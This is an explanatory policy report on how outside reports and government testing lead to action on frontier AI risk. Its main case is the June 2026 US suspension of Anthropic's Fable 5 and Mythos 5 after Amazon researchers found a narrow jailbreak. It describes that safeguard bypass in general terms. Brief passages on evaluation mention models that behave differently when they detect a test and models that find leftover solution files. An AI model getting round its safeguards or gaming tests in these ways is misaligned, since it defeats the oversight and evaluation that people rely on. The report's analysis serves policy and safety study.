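# Outside Reports and Government Testing as Triggers for Action on Frontier AI Risk

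## What must a government know before it restricts an AI model, and who can tell it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments take an interest because some of the abilities that customers pay for could also contribute to severe harm. A model that finds software flaws for the people who maintain the software can also find them for an attacker, and one that explains virology to students might help somebody make a biological weapon. Such an ability is usually called a dangerous capability. Developers use safeguards to try to keep users away from it. They train the model to refuse certain requests, or they run a classifier, a separate program that screens the traffic and blocks what it flags. A jailbreak is a way of getting past the safeguards, and it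 is called narrow if it works for a few requests and universal if it works for most.

Governments usually rely on outside reports to learn that a model is dangerous, and they must decide whether to act on a report or test the model first. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because of one reported jailbreak. In policy debates, testing the model first is called "in-house evaluation", meaning that the government's own staff run the tests rather than the company that made the model.

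Four public bodies matter most. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests commercial models under agreements with their developers. The government renamed it CAISSI in autumn 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, leads work on a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities under a June 2026 executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises the order. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. It has no direct regulatory powers, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the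 EU's AI Act.

### Four kinds of finding

A report about a model can address what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, what it has already done in the world, or whether its developer follows its own rules. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, though people often argue as if it did.

A jailbreak matters only to the extent that it gives attackers a capability that other available models lack. For example, a researcher might show that a model which normally refuses to look for software flaws will do so when the request is framed as a repair job. The safeguard has failed, but if the flaws the model found were minor and already public, and rival models find the same ones when asked openly, an attacker gains nothing from the jailbreak. To know whether a jailbreak matters, somebody has to measure the capabilities of both the model and its rivals.

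Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the jailbreak behind the June order in similar terms. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that description, and the argument also has a gap, because a trick that turned up minor flaws in one codebase might turn up serious ones in another. The comparison with rival models has to use hard tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked alike on several cyber benchmarks because both scored close to the maximum, while Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits (working attacks built on a flaw). A more basic objection to the comparison is that if every developer may point to the others, the accepted level of danger can rise gradually without anyone having approved it.

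A government can also make the reverse mistake and treat a capability result as evidence about safeguards. Developers often give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense for measuring capability, but an alarming score on such a test is not evidence that a paying customer could get the same help. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured capability and safeguards separately in twelve commercial models, in chemistry and biology. Models with similar hazardous knowledge differed markedly in their resistance to persistent manipulation, and when manipulation succeeded, the most resistant models' answers were no less usable. The study's automated grader gave much higher scores than three human experts did, so its rankings of the models are more trustworthy than its absolute scores.

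An incident, such as a break-in by an AI agent, proves that the agent was capable of it at least once, with the tools it had. But showing that a model is capable of harm does not prove that harm will occur. Jin and colleagues stress that harm also depends on where the model runs, what the user intends and what filters act on the output.

Whether a developer has followed its own safety policy is a separate question from whether its model is dangerous, and prompting the model will not show whether the developer complied. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to use non-public information to check companies' claims and practices against their stated policies, the applicable regulations and industry practice. They note that a model can cause harm even if the company never deploys it externally, and tests of public products would miss that.

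### How a capability evaluation works

In a capability evaluation, the testers have to work to get the model to perform well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are nine countries and the European Union, describes the procedure for automated tests in its *Best Practice* (2026).

Evaluators first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, such as the ability to find and exploit flaws in web software. Then they choose tasks, which must be hard enough to distinguish between strong models. The tasks must also be secret where possible, because a model trained on the answers will score higher than it should.

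The next consideration is elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of several answers, running it in a software loop where it can correct itself, and having several copies of it criticise each other. According to research that AISI cites, such techniques can improve performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. But if evaluators refine their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score, the score partly reflects that refinement. NAAIMES therefore suggests splitting the tasks into three groups: two to five tasks for free experiment, about 70–80% for tuning the set-up, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final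 run.

Scoring is simple when a program can check the answer. Otherwise, another language model grades the output against a rubric, and humans should check a sample of its grades. The relevant success rate depends on how many attempts the user can make. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, twenty attempts produce at least one success about 64% of the time. The 64% figure is relevant to an attacker who can easily retry many times, while the 5% figure is relevant to a customer who needs the model to work the first time.

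The result is then compared with a threshold, a level at which the developer or the government has said in advance that it will act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's procedure. The company runs preliminary tests. If these cannot rule out proficiency, it runs in-depth tests with prompt engineering, further training and tools, and then judges whether the model has met the threshold. The assessment gave this procedure half marks on elicitation because the company never showed that its effort would match a real attacker's. Another weakness is that the procedure, as the company words it, leaves serious elicitation to the in-depth tests, so a model that underperforms in the preliminary tests may never undergo it.

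### Why a negative result is weaker than a positive one

One success shows that the model can do the task, but a failure can have many causes besides inability. The model may have refused, the prompt may have suited it badly, or the provider may have served a degraded copy. The model may also have behaved differently because something in the input suggested a test, and NAAIMES warns that a model may have picked up on the test even if it never mentions it. Failures can also happen by chance. A model that succeeds one time in four will fail ten runs in a row about 6% of the time.

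UK AISI's results show why testers must be careful about concluding that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test. Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated network built around industrial control systems. AISI declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. Its performance on AISI's simulations was also still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The Decoder reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos later completed all of the simulations, but that checkpoint is a different model, so its success does not prove that the older one could have done the same.

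AISI also found that models solved around 8% of its narrower cyber tasks only when the token budget was high. The measured pace of progress depended on the budget too. According to The Decoder's account of AISI's work, the length of task that models could handle doubled every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens, compared with 67 to 91 days otherwise. This is why *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, treats a capability claim without its elicitation method as "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

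According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests could not rule out that a model had a given harmful capability. Fifteen months later, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, wrote in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it was still notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

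Positive results can also be wrong, because models sometimes find a solution file left in the test environment or look the answer up online. But a sceptic can check a claimed success by reading the transcript and running the test again. The only way to check a failure is to try harder to elicit the capability. A replicated positive result is therefore decent grounds for a restriction if other models lack the ability, whereas a negative result shows only that these testers, with this budget, did not find the capability.

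### From finding to remedy

Someone finds a problem and reports it, the report is verified, and a government decides what to do and carries out a remedy. This process can fail at any step.

The report has to reach an office whose staff can understand it. Sometimes a law requires the report, but often the reporter must choose where to send it, and in the United States the choice is not obvious. The Commerce Department has made CAISI the primary contact for industry on testing, but the June executive order gives the Treasury the lead on a clearinghouse for AI-related vulnerabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service.

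How to verify a finding depends on its kind. Verifying a capability or a jailbreak requires replication, which means independently repeating the test to see whether the result holds. Replication requires the exact model version, prompts, settings and logs, and a record of whether the safeguards were on. Investigators reconstruct an incident from server records, because it can't be replicated. Verifying misconduct by a developer requires documents and interviews.

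The people who verify a model's risks seldom decide what to do about them. Transformer reported that CAISI played only a peripheral part in the Fable decision, though its staff seem to have tested the model days before. It also reported that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to heed CAISI. Even a good test may therefore have no effect on what the government or the companies do.

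A government's response should fit what was found. If a safeguard is weak, the developer can often fix it while the model stays in use. If the model has a capability that no other model offers, limits on who can use it may be justified. After an incident, the urgent tasks are to contain it and warn others who might be exposed. If the developer broke a promise, the government should demand records or impose a penalty. Withdrawing the model from everyone is the least targeted response, and proof that a safeguard failed once is not enough to justify it.

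### Who can report, and what it costs them

Anything that reaches a government from someone other than its own testers is an outside report. The possible reporters see very different things.

| Reporter | What they can see | What they may gain | What they may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Internal tests, training, usage logs, unreleased models | Official trust; the first account of events | Time to market, revenue, the right to sell the model |
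| Another company | The public product, or partner access; attacks on its own systems | Protection for itself; trouble for a rival | A business relationship; credibility if it competes |
| Third-party evaluator | Whatever the developer's contract allows | Reputation, further work | Future access |
| Independent researcher | The public product | Publication, recognition | The account; money for lawyers |
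| Employee | Test results, internal warnings, skipped steps | Little, beyond a clear conscience | Job, shares, career |
| Victim | The damage and its own records, often not which model caused it | Help, compensation | Reputation, if its security was poor |

A report can be true even when its source has one of these interests. If a rival with a commercial motive has found a real flaw, others can confirm it by replicating the result. These interests matter more for what people leave out, because replicating a reported result doesn't reveal what went unreported.

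Brundage and colleagues write that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, from which outsiders can rarely tell under what conditions a developer ran its tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Developers that give outsiders access can still influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Researchers who test models without an invitation risk losing access or receiving legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). A lack of outside complaints is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe, for much the same reason that a test's failure to find a danger is.

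A government's own testers can bring national-security information to the work, as AISI has argued, which gives them an advantage over everyone in the table. How much they can learn about the model itself depends on what they can obtain. CAISI has evaluated unreleased models, but Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reported that New York's state testing programme, which began in November 2026, can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its scientists will therefore see less of a new model than an ordinary employee of the company that built it.

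## How did an outside report lead the United States to suspend Claude Fable 5?

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and switched both off that Friday night. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme it had started in April to let trusted companies find and repair flaws in their own software.

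### Testing before the launch

According to Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not break down the hours, so outsiders cannot tell how much time the government's testers spent.

Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks and designed for them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company set its classifiers to block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of exploits, as well as ambiguous requests and many that were probably harmless. Someone who bypassed the classifiers would then usually get help only with harmless work that Anthropic had blocked as a precaution. This design frustrated legitimate users. It also meant that a bypass was not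 in itself evidence of danger, because it might not provide anything an attacker would want.

Anthropic and the administration disagree about what they had settled before the launch. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government had not objected. Two days later, Anthropic made a stronger claim in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), that the government had explicitly approved the release. Axios cited no document for either claim. Several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the first test case for the new executive order on advanced AI.

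### Amazon's warning

Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to the Mythos models because of the danger cyberattacks posed to banks.

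There are two accounts of how that conversation came about. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy brought up the finding on a call about something else, and that White House officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. But a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to an administration request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). The government learned of the jailbreak almost by accident if the first account is right, whereas the second would mean it had asked a company with a stake in the outcome to help assess a competitor's product.

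Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning, but did not report what they had found. The companies may have provided some corroboration from their own tests, or they may only have passed on Amazon's finding.

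A shutdown would hurt Amazon as Anthropic's investor and cloud provider, but might help it as a competitor. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was among the first companies to get access through Glasswing. AI Central's *Investor and Informant* points out that Amazon is also Anthropic's main cloud provider and sells competing models through its Bedrock service. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected his comments to lead to export controls, and nobody has produced evidence that he wanted them. Amazon would say only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

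### The order of 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at about 1 p.m. the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. One official, however, told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

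Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took part in three calls with officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and posed much less risk than a jailbreak that removed all the safeguards. Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded, according to Cai and Haslett. Anthropic received the formal directive at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

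The directive was an export control. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed government approval before making either model available to any user abroad or any foreign national anywhere, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Under the US doctrine of "deemed exports", giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

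The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter relied on powers not designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those that customers use only by sending requests to a model on the company's servers. He thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. This is one lawyer's opinion, but it is reasonable because the order had no known precedent.

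Even supporters of export controls on AI found the order's reach odd. In The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation complained that the order barred Canadian and British staff at Anthropic from research and development. Nationality is also a poor guide to whether a user will misuse a jailbreak. If the technique was dangerous, American criminals could misuse it too, and the order as written would have left them with access.

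### What the Amazon researchers had shown

The researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. They used publicly catalogued flaws and code in which they had deliberately planted flaws. They reported no new vulnerabilities in real software, according to Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who described the material in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026).

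Anthropic's first public account, on 12 June, described only the discovery of a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. It left out the exploit demonstration, which Anthropic mentioned in its longer account of 30 June. The demonstration was the part of the outside report most likely to alarm an official, so omitting it made the government's reaction look stranger than it was.

Anthropic shared the report with Moussouris, who thought the government had misread it. She argued that defenders need AI models to find flaws and test repairs, and that this work looks much like an attack. She also said that blocking the technique would make models worse at finding bugs. Moussouris has advised the US government on export controls and knows the field, but Anthropic chose her as a reviewer. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said he had also reviewed the research. According to TechSpot,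 he saw "some valid findings" but no unique capabilities that would justify the response.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the report. It found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, Amazon's report did not show that Fable 5 gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere.

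This comparison used easy tasks, so it does not show how much the technique could have helped an attacker with harder targets. Anthropic also claimed that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models. Supporting that claim would require testing the technique on difficult, unpublished flaws and making a serious effort to get more out of it, and Anthropic did not describe such a test.

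Many security professionals sided with Anthropic. Stamos organised the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Lutnick and Cairncross. Its signatories asked the government to lift the order and commit to an open, scientific process for assessing AI risks. They argued that other leading models had the same issue and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). The letter had over 40 signatories by the evening of Sunday 14 June and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatures are good evidence of what practitioners thought of the order but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, since people could sign without having studied Amazon's report.

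### Did the government repeat the test?

Before it acted, the White House asked the NSA to help review the vulnerabilities, and the NSA replied that it believed users could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026). A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof".

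None of these accounts explains what the NSA did. Its specialists may have run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5, or only read the report and found it plausible. They had less than a day between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the 90-minute demand. That was long enough to try some prompts on a public product and possibly replicate the finding, but the public record does not establish that the NSA or any other government body did so before the order. Transformer reported that CAISI was peripheral to the decision.

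Replication would also have settled less than officials may have thought, because Anthropic accepted that the technique worked. The two sides disagreed about what it added beyond what rival models could already do, and no public account mentions a government comparison with those models.

The NSA was not a neutral reviewer either. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that it had been pushing for emergency export controls on Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. The NSA may still have been right, but an agency that already favours a restriction should show its evidence, or let another body check it, before the government relies on its judgement.

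### The government's case

Officials objected to Anthropic's conduct as much as to the jailbreak. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a flaw in Fable 5's guardrails, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the administration then reluctantly issued the order. He accused Anthropic of putting the continued sale of a consumer product ahead of safety, which the company had always said must come first. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes him at length. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks presented his account as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand.

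Other officials made similar complaints. One told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

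The complaint that Anthropic released a model it knew might be jailbroken is weak, because the same applies to every developer and Anthropic said so openly at the launch. Sacks's claim that it refused a fix is more serious, but disputed. The source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic's initial position was that there was no real issue and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. Perhaps both are describing the same calls, in which Anthropic argued about whether there was a problem while officials waited for it to offer a remedy. Anthropic could hardly have trained and checked a new classifier within the 90-minute deadline, so in practice officials were asking it to withdraw the models before arguing its case.

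Officials had a better argument based on the underlying model's capability. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly mattered that the flaws in Amazon's report were modest. Anthropic was relying on safeguards to stop the public from using the model's unusually strong hacking abilities, and an outside team had got past some of them within about two days. Officials could not know how much further a determined attacker would get. GPT-5.5 finds the same easy flaws, but that does not answer this worry, because GPT-5.5 would be less useful to an attacker than Mythos 5 if both lost all their safeguards.

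That is a good reason to investigate urgently, but a weaker reason for the government's order, which also covered Mythos 5. The Glasswing organisations were already using Mythos 5 with deliberately fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 gave them little they did not already have.

### The wider quarrel

An earlier dispute about who could use Mythos 5 helps explain its inclusion. Several weeks before the launch, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to its Mythos model, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, according to the Washington Post report. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some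 news accounts named as the firm, said that there was no basis for linking it with China.

Axios reported that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this episode, a couple of weeks before the Fable order. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concluded from the Post's story that Amazon's report had been the last straw. Gizmodo also noted the Post's disclosure that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper. The Post's account that the administration was already preparing to act is convenient for Amazon, but Axios' report of the earlier threat supports it.

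Albergotti also reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He could not establish which group or how the White House had learned of it. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order. Without more evidence, the suspicion may help explain the officials' thinking, but it cannot justify their actions.

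Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". A federal judge blocked the ban in March and found support for an inference of illegal retaliation, but an appeals court sided with the military in April (eWeek, *Anthropic vs Washington*, 2026). Sacks denied that this dispute played any part in the Fable order. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was legal warfare against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

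Amazon's report explains the order's timing better than its content. The quarrel over foreign access explains why the order included Mythos 5 and perhaps why it focused on nationality, although that focus may simply follow from how export-control law works. There is less evidence that the Pentagon dispute caused the order, but the dispute had left little goodwill on either side, and officials who already distrusted Anthropic were unlikely to accept its assurance that the jailbreak was minor.

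### Restoration and the new classifier

Senior Anthropic technical staff went to Washington that weekend. On Monday 15 June, a delegation met government researchers, including people from CAISI, at the Commerce Department, and Lutnick joined by telephone. By Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts say that no developer knows how to build such guardrails.

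The government eased its controls in stages. On 26 June it approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which included over 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The version with fewer safeguards came back first, probably because the government could control who received it. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5, which its customers had been without for more than eighteen days.

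In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company did not say how many attempts it tested, how much it varied them, or how often the old classifier had blocked the same technique.

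A 99% block rate is less protective than it sounds if an attacker can keep trying. If 1% of attempts get through and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The real chance could be much lower, because attempts would not be independent and Anthropic monitors accounts for repeated attacks. The 99% figure also covers only the technique that Amazon reported, not jailbreaks in general.

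The new classifier wrongly blocks more harmless requests, particularly in routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. Even a low error rate can affect many people, because almost everyone who asks for help with code is honest. If one coding request in 10,000 were malicious and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would block about 100 honest requests for every malicious one it received. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful for defensive work. Anthropic's account supports that warning but does not show how large the effect is.

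When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. But Opus 4.8 is one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's own tests. If those tests are right, the fix did little to stop an attacker from repeating what Amazon had done. It might do more to stop someone from using the same technique to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has. The comparison with other models did not establish whether anyone could have done that.

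According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards, and its researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the clearest sign that the government tested the safeguards after the order, but it comes from the company whose product CAISI was judging, and Anthropic gave no methods, scores or dates. The verdict is awkward for the government, because if CAISI thought the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, the agency with the most relevant expertise apparently did not see Amazon's bypass as evidence that they had broadly failed. But CAISI may judge safeguards by comparing them with those of other models, in which case even the strongest on the market could be too weak for a model like this one.

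### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic made several promises on the day the government lifted the controls. It will give designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside the government's evaluators. The company will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and share its new safeguards for independent testing. It will also give the government its threat reports before publishing them, provide computing power for government testing and research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

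These promises respond to weaknesses in the June episode. A government that has tested the safeguards itself can compare its own results with an outside report. But the wording leaves Anthropic a good deal of discretion, because it does not define a material advance or a significant jailbreak and sets no deadline for notifying anyone. Anthropic said that such rules should eventually become law through strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers.

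Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
- **Breadth:** how many distinct offensive tasks the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
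- **Discoverability:** how easily somebody can obtain the technique.

Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. It is creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it has opened a programme for researchers to submit potential cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5.

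How Amazon's finding would score on the scale depends on details that Anthropic has yet to settle. On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak added almost no capability. But the technique was simple and, after a week of press coverage, easy to obtain, so it would score high on discoverability and perhaps on ease of weaponisation. Averaging the four scores could make the jailbreak look fairly serious, while multiplying them would make it look trivial, since a jailbreak that adds no capability would score zero however easy it was to use. Multiplying seems to better reflect what matters, but the proposal does not say how to combine the scores, who would assign them, or what score would justify government action. Anthropic and the White House would probably have disagreed about the capability gain in June, and a shared scale would help with that only if someone both sides trusted measured it.

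### What one case can show

The Fable 5 case shows that a report from a well-placed company can lead the US government to shut down a widely used model in about a day. It is poor evidence that outside reports are unreliable, because Amazon's researchers demonstrated a real bypass and Anthropic confirmed that it worked. If the government made a mistake, it was in interpreting the finding.

The case also does not prove that Fable 5's pre-launch testers missed something important. They may have found similar narrow jailbreaks and judged them harmless. Without their records, outsiders cannot tell whether Amazon discovered something new or drew a different conclusion about something the testers had already seen.

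The public evidence does not show whether the order prevented an attack. Officials have not published any example of someone using the technique to do harm, but they may have evidence they cannot release, and a successful shutdown would leave no attack to observe. It is also unclear whether the government would have treated another developer the same way. Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months, and there is no case of a company on good terms with the White House facing a similar report.

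The order could discourage or encourage future reporting, and a single episode cannot show which effect will be larger. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage developers from being open with the government about their models. Companies that buy or host a model might also hesitate to report a flaw if they expect to lose the product, while a competitor might be more eager to report one.

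The case suggests that the need for speed did not justify skipping the comparison with other models. Anthropic said in its statement on the night of the order that it had already checked other models, including GPT-5.5, for the capability described in Amazon's report. The company had an interest in the result and may have had the report longer than the government did. But government testers with the same prompts and access to the same public models could have begun their own check that Friday.

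## Which laws bring findings to a government, and what may it then do?

No known law required Amazon to tell the US government about Fable 5, and the order that followed relied on export-control powers unconnected to any reporting duty. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws to make reporting more regular, but these mostly require developers to report harm that has already happened. Authorities tend to receive findings that a model could cause harm only through the developer's own paperwork. Among the governments compared here, only the EU can compel a developer to hand over a model for testing.

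| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Can the recipient verify? | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Yes, by demanding documents or testing the model | Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines |
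| California SB 53, incidents | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, an authority such as the police | It has no power to test the model | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53, internal use | Large frontier developers | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | It sees a summary only | The same penalties |
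| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | State testers work from public information | Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | Developers of the largest models | Training plans, security measures and test results | Continuing; quarterly under a proposed rule | Commerce Department | It could ask further questions | No power to stop a release |
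| United Kingdom | Nobody, under any AI-specific statute | None | None | UK AISI, if a developer volunteers the information | Yes, if the developer agrees to a test | Nothing |

### What the EU requires of developers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A provider is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. A systemic risk is one that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

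Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to document the results. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, which include a death, serious harm to a person's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

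A dangerous test result therefore does not count as a serious incident. If a company's staff discover that a released model can help design a pathogen, the company must mitigate the risk and keep a record, but the incident rule does not require it to alert anyone until the model has contributed to harm.

The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each new model around the time of release, with the results of their evaluations and their reasons for finding the risk acceptable. They must update the report if they have grounds to think those reasons no longer hold. The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first incident report, counted from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

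- **2 days** for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.
- **5 days** for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or an escape by the model itself.
- **10 days** for a death.
- **15 days** for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

The company sends an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days after that.

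Signing the Code is voluntary. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission, though Meta publicly refused in 2025. Under Article 55, a company that does not follow the Code must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The company must still report incidents, but the Commission would have to argue case by case what counts as undue delay.

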